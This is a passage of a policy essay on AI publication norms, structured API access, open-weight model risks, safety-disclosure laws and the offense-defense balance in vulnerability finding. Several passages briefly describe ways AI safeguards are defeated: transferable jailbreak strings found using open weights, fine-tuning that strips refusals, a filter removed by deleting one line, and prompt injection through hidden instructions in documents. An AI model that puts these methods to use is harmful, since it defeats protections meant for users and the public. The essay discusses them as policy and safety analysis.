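2. They should make talking about consequences a normal part of research.
3. Research leaders should review risks early in a project, when it is still easy to change.
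4. Leaders should commend people who point out possible harm.
5. Conferences and journals should judge how seriously authors have engaged with the consequences of their work.
6. A separate panel with wider expertise should decide whether a paper is too risky to publish in full.

The Partnership separated the assessment of a paper's consequences from the assessment of its quality because the two take different expertise. It also warned against relying only on the risks that authors listed, since authors who feared rejection might hide serious ones. The panel could ask authors to remove details, release a model in stages or give the code only to vetted people. The figure for computing power would help the panel estimate what an attacker would need to copy the work.

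The Partnership also advised authors to focus on the capability their own paper adds and to cite earlier work for the general risks. This would keep hundreds of papers from repeating the same paragraph about surveillance. But Shevlane and Dafoe had advised researchers to judge a whole line of work by its likely results, and an author who considers only one paper's contribution may never do that. The Partnership acknowledged that a small improvement could push a harmful technology past a tipping point, and left such cases to the panel.

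The recommendations were voluntary, and the Partnership called them a first step. It still thought the responsible course for most research was to publish as widely as possible.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact," covering possible good and bad consequences for society. The computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues had proposed such statements in 2018, because AI papers tended to mention benefits and leave out risks. The organizers were also responding to criticism of papers from the previous year's conference, including one on generating a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice.

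Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which the conference allowed when the work had no foreseeable application. The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers.

Authors used synonyms of "positive" an average of 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Word counts are a crude measure, since an author can use a negative word to deny that a problem exists, but the imbalance fits authors' incentive to get their papers accepted by the conference. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 statements more closely, examining how specific and how certain authors were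 about consequences and what they recommended to prevent harm.

Some authors took the task seriously. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2.

NeurIPS also introduced an ethics review for papers that ordinary reviewers had flagged. Thirteen papers went through it in 2020, and the conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds. The next year it replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that asked authors whether they had discussed negative effects, and it recruited 105 ethics reviewers. It rejected one paper on ethical grounds that year and accepted eight on condition that the authors made changes.

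Shevlane concluded that the system mainly taught researchers to reflect on their work and did little to stop dangerous technology from spreading. The usual remedy for a paper with a problem was to reword its impact statement. Conferences are also badly placed to do more, because they judge papers one at a time, after the research is finished and often after the authors have posted it online.

Shevlane contrasted this with a 1939 attempt by nuclear physicists. Leo Szilard and others arranged for *Physical Review* to register papers on fission when they arrived but delay publishing them, so that researchers could still prove they had been first. The scheme failed because a French team published the key result in *Nature*. NeurIPS has never tried anything similar, and it would face the same difficulty with many more research groups.

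### Proposals to check safety claims

By 2026, some researchers were more worried about what companies left out when they said their models were safe. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, proposed that authors list every such claim in a paper and choose one of three levels of disclosure for the evidence:

- **Public.** The authors release the test questions, code and scoring rules, so that anyone can repeat the test.
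- **Controlled.** A confidential panel or approved auditors inspect the material. The public gets a summary and the reasons for any redactions.
- **Restricted.** No outsider sees the material. The authors may mention the result but can't use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

Suppose a company writes that its model gives no significant help to people trying to make biological weapons. Publishing the test questions might be dangerous, so the company could show them to the panel instead. If it refused, it could still report that it had run a test, but not that the model had passed a safety threshold.

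This would let authors keep dangerous details private without asking readers to take the conclusion on trust. However, a conference can set rules only for the papers it receives. Companies publish many of their safety results themselves, and a company that disliked the rules could stop submitting such papers.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a similar four-level "disclosure ladder" and a procedure for deciding whether information is too hazardous to share. A pilot study for this proposal found that none of ten safety papers cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, but that would still be low for a field whose errors could be very harmful.

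### GPT-3 behind an interface

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published a paper about it in May 2020 but did not release the weights. In June it announced its first commercial product, an application programming interface (API) that lets a customer's software send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive a response.

One OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the API followed up on "some unfinished business from GPT-2." OpenAI could decide when to release each GPT-2 model but had no control afterwards. The API let it vet developers before they launched a product, scan inputs and outputs, cut off people who broke the rules, and change the rules as it learned more. Outside researchers could also study GPT-3 without being given a copy, so OpenAI no longer needed the kind of agreement it had negotiated with its four GPT-2 partners.

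The API started around January 2020 as a tool for OpenAI staff to experiment with GPT-3, not as a safety measure. They then realized it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and an employee recalled "a slight incentive to try and make some money."

The researchers had delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months and deliberately made it long and dull to avoid speeding up the field. Selling access to the model worked against this first precaution. In July, early users posted demonstrations of GPT-3 writing working software, and the model became one of the most hyped AI systems up to that time.

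OpenAI kept its lead over open copies much longer with GPT-3 than with GPT-2. About two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had released an open version of the same size. The closest attempt came from EleutherAI, a loose research collective that Connor Leahy helped lead. Leahy had withheld his copy of GPT-2, but he now wanted researchers to have a model like GPT-3 so they could learn how to make later ones safe. In February 2022, EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

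EleutherAI was slow mainly because it struggled to get enough computing power. Google's free computing program had been enough for copies of GPT-2, but it could not provide enough chips this time. The cloud company CoreWeave then offered to supply them, but a global shortage delayed its orders. Shevlane called the protection created by this scarcity a "compute moat." Unlike the staged release of GPT-2, it did not depend on persuading a student in Munich to hold back.

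Most companies that could afford to train such models had their own reasons not to give them away. Cohere, in Canada, and AI21 Labs, in Israel, sold access under rules much like OpenAI's. Shevlane found that in AI21's terms of use, the company's name often linked to OpenAI's charter, apparently by mistake.

### The argument for structured access

In *Structured access* (2022), Shevlane turned this practice into a general proposal. Developers would control how people interact with a model, so that people could use its safe capabilities but not its dangerous ones. Use controls limit what people can do with the model, and modification controls stop them from removing those limits by altering or reverse-engineering it. A developer that lets people download the weights largely gives up both, so structured access works best when the model stays on the developer's computers.

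Structured access responds to a problem that Shevlane and Dafoe left open in 2020. Most of the alternatives to full publication that they considered involved sharing less information or sharing it with fewer people. Shevlane now argued that a developer that withholds enough to stop misuse may also stop most of the good uses. With structured access, the developer can instead offer the tool widely and decide which uses to allow.

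The voice-cloning example shows how effective access controls have to be. Full publication equipped half of the attackers who would otherwise have lacked the method, and raised expected harm from 0.30 to 0.52. Suppose the researcher sells access instead, and defenders learn just as much from the service. If the provider blocks 80% of the attackers who would have used it, the share of those attackers equipped falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Expected harm is then (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.296, slightly below the 0.30 expected with no disclosure, and honest customers can use the tool. If the provider blocks only half of them, expected harm is 0.38.

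These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that an interface's safety depends on how well it is monitored. The benefit also disappears if another developer publishes a similar model, since attackers can use that one instead.

Refusing all access also has drawbacks. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's summary of the proposal, warns that outsiders who can't study a model can't gain the understanding needed to make it safe. But an interface may not give researchers enough access. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, a later report from Oxford and GovAI, identifies the kinds of access that projects in four research areas need, including the ability to modify a model's parameters, which an ordinary interface doesn't offer.

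Critics also object that structured access concentrates power, because the developer decides who may use the model and for what. Some participants in the 2017 Oxford workshop had raised the same objection to central access licensing. In the case of GPT-3, Shevlane responded that a company with this much control can take responsibility for how people use its model, and that governments can regulate the company, though this is reassuring only if they do.

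Structured access does much less to prevent racing, because it protects the model but competitors can still learn from the developer's success. Leahy told Shevlane that before GPT-3, most researchers had thought it silly to simply make models bigger, and that this had usefully slowed the field. In his view, OpenAI "just torched all of that." Anyone who read the paper or tried the API could see that making models bigger worked.

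### Degrees of release

Irene Solaiman, first author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, later moved to Hugging Face, which hosts open models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most read about the system | DeepMind's Gopher |
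| Gradual or staged | Get more access over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use the system through a website or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Build on it and study it remotely | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model, without all the materials used to make it | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Download the model, data and code | BLOOM |

More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and harder for the developer to control. However, restricted access is less secure than it looks. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Researchers also used GPT-3's API to work out the sizes of the models behind it.

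Solaiman found that restricted releases of language models became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally fairly open, while more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed. GPT-2's example may not have caused the change, because large models were becoming expensive to train and valuable to sell at about the same time.

Some researchers wanted an outside body to help make these decisions. In 2022 a group at Stanford called for shared norms and for a review board to oversee the release of large models to outside researchers. A year later, Solaiman wrote that there was still no standards body for release. Each company chose how openly to release its models, and people still disagreed about whether the public should be able to download the weights of the most capable ones.

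### Safety or commerce?

When OpenAI released GPT-3, it withheld the weights but published the model's size and much of how it was trained. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the hardware, the data and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

Google DeepMind had been among the most prolific publishers of AI research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had tightened its review of papers and could hold back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. Such a delay protects a commercial lead. It would also slow an AI race slightly, but only if rivals didn't make the same discoveries in that time.

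Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is withholding information for safety or for commercial advantage, as the Partnership on AI noted in 2021, because the same secret may be both dangerous and valuable. One rough test is whether the company also withholds information that would help neither an attacker nor a competitor very much. A company that kept secrets only for safety would have little reason to do so.

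By this test, much of the secrecy isn't about safety. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100, and a weighted average for the leading developers had fallen by 9 points in a year. No major developer adequately reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. That information would help outsiders judge whether a model's test scores were inflated, and it is hard to see how a criminal could use it. Similarly, Shevlane suggested in 2022 that OpenAI could publish statistics on what people used GPT-3 for, which would have revealed nothing about how to build it.

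Details of training methods are a harder case. They help competitors most, so developers have a commercial reason to hide them, but Bostrom's argument about races gives a safety reason too. The history of the API also suggests that safety and profit can support the same policy. Both require the developer to control access, and OpenAI could afford to police GPT-3 partly because customers were paying for it. Safety concerns probably shaped the rules of access, while commercial interests had more influence on whether OpenAI offered a product at all. OpenAI launched the product even though safety and commerce conflicted over publicity for GPT-3.

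### Laws that require openness about safety

Companies published less about how their models worked but more about how they managed risk. Twelve leading developers issued or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These typically describe which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, many companies had promised to write such frameworks, and lawmakers later made some of these commitments mandatory.

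California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, give them 72 hours to report an incident and fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, also calls for frameworks and incident reports. Much of that information goes to regulators rather than to the public.

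Regulators can also ask about models that a company uses only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and submit quarterly summaries. The EU code requires a description of how a model has been used, including to develop other models. Neither specifies what developers should disclose about these internal uses.

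Charnock and colleagues proposed questions such as how long models work without human direction and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They acknowledged that if a company disclosed moving computing power to internal research, its rivals might speed up their own. They therefore suggested publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

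Laws in California and New York require companies to publish their safety frameworks but not their code or weights. This distinction between openness about safety and openness about code is quite close to Bostrom's. The worry about revealing internal research also closely resembles his worry that openness about capabilities could intensify a race.

But the laws require less than Bostrom recommended. He wanted developers to share safety techniques so that others could use them, while the laws mainly hold each company to its own promises. A company may say in its framework that it monitors its models for signs of sabotage without explaining the monitor well enough for a rival to build one.

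The published evidence can be thin even for that purpose. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. Vishwarupe and colleagues considered this the most cooperative disclosure they could observe. But Anthropic had redacted key parts of the risk report, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the results that mattered for safety. Anthropic's policy is to give external reviewers private versions of such reports, which is similar to controlled disclosure except that the company sets the terms.

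### Oxford's influence after 2019

Oxford researchers mostly named, studied and refined practices that others had started. They most clearly influenced norms for papers. The Partnership on AI thanked Shevlane and several other Oxford researchers for feedback on its 2021 recommendations, which used Bostrom's 2011 definition of an information hazard and repeatedly cited an article on impact statements that Dafoe had co-written. The idea for the statements came from Hecht and his colleagues, but GovAI published a guide to writing them for NeurIPS, and a Future of Humanity Institute researcher was among those who analyzed them with Ashurst.

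Oxford's connection with structured access goes back to the 2018 report on malicious use, which described something very similar. Some of the report's authors worked at OpenAI, but the company didn't need the report to think of an API, because other companies were already selling AI services that way. Shevlane later explained why the arrangement could be safer than publication and gave it a name that others adopted, including Solaiman, who used it a year later when she described API access.

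There is less reason to attribute the companies' growing secrecy or the disclosure laws to Oxford. Competition would explain much of the secrecy even if nobody had written about the risks of openness. A legislator who had never read Bostrom could also want safety plans to be public and code to stay private, to protect the public while respecting trade secrets. Bostrom's 2017 paper anticipated this distinction, but the companies' own frameworks and their promises in Seoul were more direct precedents for the laws.

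## Should the weights of capable models be public?

Developers can probably publish the weights of most models safely, but they have good reason to withhold a model that would give many attackers a serious new ability. The main difficulty is identifying those models. Supporters of restriction have relied heavily on Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 paper. The main critics of restriction reply that a release should be judged by how much it adds to existing dangers, but the same paper makes a similar point.

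### What is different about weights

A developer that publishes weights can't take them back. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) says there is no "undo" function if serious harm follows. Even a limited release can become a public one. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA only to approved researchers, and someone leaked them a week later.

Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards. Users could turn off the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is harder to undo, but fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can undo it, and can sometimes add dangerous abilities. This costs far less than building a model. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train, while the chips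 to run it rented for about $4 an hour.

The developer also can't see what people do with the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies hosting open models for customers might help with monitoring, but nobody can monitor a copy on a private computer.

Publishing one model's weights can weaken the safeguards of other models. Researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, whose weights were secret.

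The lack of control also makes open weights attractive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw.

### The case for restriction

Seger and several of her co-authors worked at GovAI, and they thanked Shevlane for his comments. They thought open-source AI had done much more good than harm up to 2023, but they worried that "highly capable" models might soon appear and help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They argued that developers should not publish the weights of some of these models, "at least initially," and that governments should enforce safety measures where the stakes were high enough.

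One argument against making weights public is that flaws in an open model can persist in all the products that other developers build on it. When a company fixes a flaw in ordinary software, users usually want the update because it protects them. But a safety update to an AI model often removes an ability, so people who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version.

Seger and colleagues also argued that developers could provide many of the benefits of open source in other ways:

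| Benefit | How much open weights help | Other ways to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks on safety | A lot, especially for complex problems that appear only after fine-tuning | Vetted auditors and testers, staged release through an interface, rewards for reporting safety problems |
| Faster useful progress | Most for new applications, less for the most advanced research, which needs money and computing power | Plugins that the developer reviews, special interfaces for researchers, downloads for vetted partners, large prizes for safety research |
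| Wider control over AI | Some, mostly for people who can already build software | Public deliberation, democratic structures inside companies, regulation, sharing of profits |

Staged release could also test whether it would be safe to publish the weights. If a developer had to add many safeguards as it widened access through an interface, that would be a strong sign that people would misuse the weights, since they could remove all those safeguards.

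These alternatives have weaknesses, many of which Seger and colleagues acknowledged. A company that chooses its own auditors may choose friendly ones. Researchers can end up with "independence by permission," where they are free to report what they find but the company decides what they can study. Seger and colleagues suggested that an independent body could decide who gets access. Rewarding the public for reporting problems may not reveal much. An early OpenAI trial brought in more than 1,500 reports but seemed to reveal few problems that its own testers had missed.

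### How the 2020 argument changed

Seger and colleagues went through most of the factors in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework to argue that open release favors attackers more in AI than in ordinary software. They described the factors accurately but misstated Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion, writing that the two tentatively expected open publication to favor offense "as AI models grow in capability and complexity."

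In their 2020 paper, Shevlane and Dafoe said that publication may be net negative for security "in a significant fraction of cases." They also expected more powerful AI to create more opportunities for misuse. But they didn't forecast that publication will increasingly favor attackers, and that doesn't follow from more opportunities for misuse, because more powerful AI can also help defenders.

Seger and colleagues discussed weights, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe had discussed AI research in general, from basic insights to trained models. Shevlane and Dafoe were mostly concerned with weaknesses in society, but much of Seger and colleagues' argument is about flaws in the models themselves. They argued that these flaws are hard to fix because nobody fully understands how large models work, some problems come from the training data, and a model can't reliably distinguish a malicious instruction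 hidden in a document from a genuine one. They also argued that preventing misuse may require changes to social systems, which is the only reason they credited to Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 paper.

The forecast could still be right, and Seger and colleagues called it tentative. But it is their own, and it needs evidence that the 2020 paper doesn't contain.

### The marginal risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues replied that critics of open models often described a danger without showing that open models made it worse. An open model might give accurate information about a dangerous virus, for instance, but so does the internet. The question should be about marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. They proposed six steps for assessing it:

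1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Work out how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Work out what defenses already exist, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The framework is based on threat modeling, a method from computer security, but has a lot in common with Shevlane and Dafoe's. Steps 2 and 4, like counterfactual possession, concern what attackers could do anyway. Step 5 covers whether a solution exists and how hard it is to spread.

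Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies of misuse, each on a different danger, and found six incomplete. One was Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, which Kapoor's team judged to be missing three steps, including evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor's team stressed that an incomplete study wasn't necessarily flawed, but that it couldn't show by itself that open models had made society less safe.

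"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" makes preliminary assessments of the marginal risk from open models in two areas. It rates the risk as low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models to find flaws first. It rates the risk as considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made these much easier to produce, had already caused clear harm and could run on a phone. Since nobody could recall the models, the paper recommends acting against versions fine-tuned for this purpose and against the websites that spread the images.

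This was a strong reply to claims about 2024 models but a weaker one to Seger and colleagues, who worried mainly about later models. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies which found that language models gave people little more help with a biological attack than the internet did. That finding is compatible with Anthropic's view, which Seger and colleagues had quoted, that such effects were "likely small today" but could become significant in two or three years.

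The framework also doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that it can't be used to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits or to account for dangers nobody has thought of. They set aside AI takeover scenarios and didn't apply the framework to Bostrom's race between developers.

### What governments have done

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a report on open weights that President Biden had ordered. The agency framed the question in terms of marginal risk. It concluded that there wasn't enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, and recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act.

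Since then, US policy has mostly favored open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release them. In July 2026, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies signed an open letter against "premature restrictions," arguing that these would harm competition and drive users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

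In August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a voluntary framework for testing new models before release. It leaves out American open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, says that the framework covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that open models might have to be reviewed later if their abilities jump. Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

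The exemption is nearly the reverse of what Seger and colleagues recommended. If testers find a problem in a closed model after its release, the developer can still restrict or withdraw the model. With an open model, testing before release is the last chance to prevent harm. The exemption makes more sense if American open models are well behind the closed ones, but a regulator would have to test them to know whether they are.

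The plan also doesn't cover Chinese developers, which publish many of the strongest open models. By mid-October 2026 the United States had not put them on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). A ban would have limited effect on criminals, who could keep using copies they had already downloaded.

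### OpenAI's worst-case tests

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it tested how dangerous the larger of the two models could become in the hands of a skilled attacker. Its researchers trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests and then tried to make it as capable as possible in two areas. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges.

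The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both areas. It was slightly more capable in biology than other developers' open models, but it didn't greatly advance what was available. OpenAI treated these results as a reason to release the weights.

This comes much closer than an ordinary safety test to what Seger and colleagues had asked for, because they wanted developers to consider how people might alter a model after release. It also gives some evidence for step 4 of the marginal risk framework. But it measured what the model could do, not how much harm people would do with it. Attackers might also later find better training methods or connect the model to better tools, and by then OpenAI couldn't withdraw it.

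### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

If people can remove a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered and some on unfiltered data, then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed.

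The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after the main training were more than ten times easier to overcome. Filtering didn't noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. An attacker who already has the right documents could get around much of the protection. The models were also small, and a more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from what it does know. Filtering may be less suitable for cybersecurity, since a model that is good at finding and fixing errors in code has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

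Shevlane later described a choice between withholding a model and controlling how people use it. With filtering, a developer could also publish the weights of a model that lacks some of the abilities it might otherwise have had. Filtering would help most where the dangerous knowledge is narrow and few honest users need it.

### Tests of Chinese models in 2026

By 2026 the strongest open-weight models were good enough at hacking for governments to test them regularly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined one from the Beijing company Z.ai in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did.

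CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place, whereas OpenAI tested gpt-oss after training its refusals out. CAISI warned that people who run GLM-5.2 themselves can remove its refusals. CAISI's safeguard results therefore show only how easily someone could misuse the model by asking it for help, and they are a poor guide to the worst case.

In July, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a more capable model from Moonshot, another Chinese company. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. No one was defending the network and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected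 company would be a much harder target.

These results make part of the 2024 assessment out of date. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for tools that find flaws, but an open model can now sometimes carry out a whole attack. They had warned that their judgment assumed the balance between attackers and defenders wouldn't change dramatically as models improved.

The results still don't fully measure marginal risk. The two institutes turned off some of the American models' safeguards to test the models' full capabilities. An ordinary customer gets a version with those safeguards on, so a weaker open model might be more useful to a criminal than a stronger closed one. Marginal risk also depends on cost. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two older Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro.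 DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it against many more targets for the same money.

Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure uplift, the difference a model makes to the people using it. In November 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring it, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for superintelligence. The comment period runs until February 2027.

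Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the company used the time for a safety evaluation with vetted security partners, then published the weights.

### Can small steps add up?

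A developer can nearly always say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one published. If each new release becomes the baseline for the next, small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release looking reckless.

Suppose each new open model equips 5% of the attackers who still lack some ability. After 20 releases, 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, have it. If the last developer holds back, the figure is still about 62%. So that developer is right that its own decision hardly matters, although all 20 decisions together matter a great deal. (The numbers are invented.)

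Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to decide as if for the whole field was meant to rule out this excuse. Seger and colleagues left the advice out of their summary, though it would have helped their case. The advice conflicts with the marginal risk framework as developers usually apply it. For example, Kimi K3 was a moderate step up in hacking ability from GLM-5.2 but a very large one from the open models of 2024.

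However, the marginal comparison fits the decision that a developer faces. If Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 would still have been available, and honest users would have gone without a better model. The argument about small steps is therefore more useful to governments, or to a group of developers acting together, than to one company. It also depends on defenses not improving. If they improve as fast as the models, 20 small steps may leave people no less safe than before.

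One solution is for a developer to compare its model with two baselines, one being what is already available and the other a fixed point, such as the open models of a particular year. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows analysts to use baselines other than the status quo. Another solution is to set an absolute limit in advance, for example that nobody should publish a model that can reliably break into a defended company network. OpenAI's "High" level works somewhat like this, but each company sets its own limit.

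### Research, competition and independence

The best-supported benefit of public weights is to research. Some safety researchers need to change a model's weights or examine what happens inside it, and AISI says some of its safety research requires weights. Scientists also need models that stay the same, because they can't repeat an experiment on a model that its developer has retired. Sometimes they need a model without safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues mention a study that simulated human behavior, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have refused to produce.

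Much of this research doesn't require the most capable model, though. Seger and colleagues pointed out that methods for studying a model's internals didn't yet work well on the largest models, and that outside researchers often couldn't afford to run them. Some research also requires more than the weights. To find out whether a model exaggerates a bias in its training data, researchers need the data, which developers of open models usually keep private.

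Open weights increase competition among companies that build products with AI, because these companies don't have to pay the model's developer or share their customers' data with it. Open weights do less for competition in training new models, because training is still expensive. They may even strengthen the company that releases them, since outsiders improve the model for free, and the company can use their improvements in its own products and hire people who already know its tools.

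Independence is the benefit closest to Bostrom's argument about monopoly. Published weights partly address his worry that a lab could stop being open whenever it liked, because the lab can't take back the models it has already released. Users can also change which requests a model refuses instead of accepting one company's rules. But they still depend on someone to train the next model, and in 2026 that is often one of a few Chinese companies, any of which could stop publishing.

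## Can a period of restricted access give defenders a lasting lead?

Restricted access can give defenders a lasting lead on particular flaws if they fix those flaws before attackers find them. Their lead in finding new flaws is much shorter, because other developers soon build similar models. Anthropic tried restricting access for the sake of ordinary software in April 2026, with its model Claude Mythos Preview. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld weaknesses their models had found in the cryptography that protects the internet. That cryptography may take years to replace.

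### Why more investment can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to the balance when attackers and defenders both invest more. They described an attack with a "contest success function":

E[S] = F(A, D)

The success an attacker can expect, E[S], depends on what the attacker invests, A, and what the defender invests, D. Other scholars had described the offense-defense balance as a fixed ratio, for example that an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome each $1 million of defenses. Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out that the ratio can change as spending grows. For example, a wall along half of a country's border does little good because an invader can go around it. If the country doubles its spending and closes the gap, its protection much more than doubles.

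They found a similar effect in software. A "zero day" is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's developers don't. Suppose a program contains N flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The number of zero days an attacker can expect is then

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N.

The attacker's expected number of zero days is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days. If each side finds five, the figure rises to 2.5. It falls back to 0.9 when each finds nine, and to zero when each finds all ten.

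Garfinkel and Dafoe called this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. When both sides find only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so extra effort gives the attacker more to use. Once the defender has found nearly all the flaws, the attacker has few left to exploit. To expect one zero day, an attacker has to find two of the ten flaws if the defender has found five, but all ten if the defender has found nine.

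In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that searching for flaws does defenders little good, since attackers have probably found different ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports his conclusion when both sides find few flaws, but not when defenders can find most of them. This suggests that better search tools could eventually help defenders, though they may do harm before then.

### Ten flaws and slow patches

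A simplified case, not from Garfinkel and Dafoe, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. The chance that attackers find a given flaw and defenders miss it is p(1 − p), so the chance that attackers find at least one flaw that defenders missed is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

This assumes that defenders immediately fix the flaws they find. If they have patched only a share f of those flaws by the time attackers strike, p(1 − p) becomes p(1 − fp). The table gives the chance that attackers have at least one usable flaw.

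| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Defenders patch all they find | Defenders patch 90% | Defenders patch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 85% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 68% | 99.9% |

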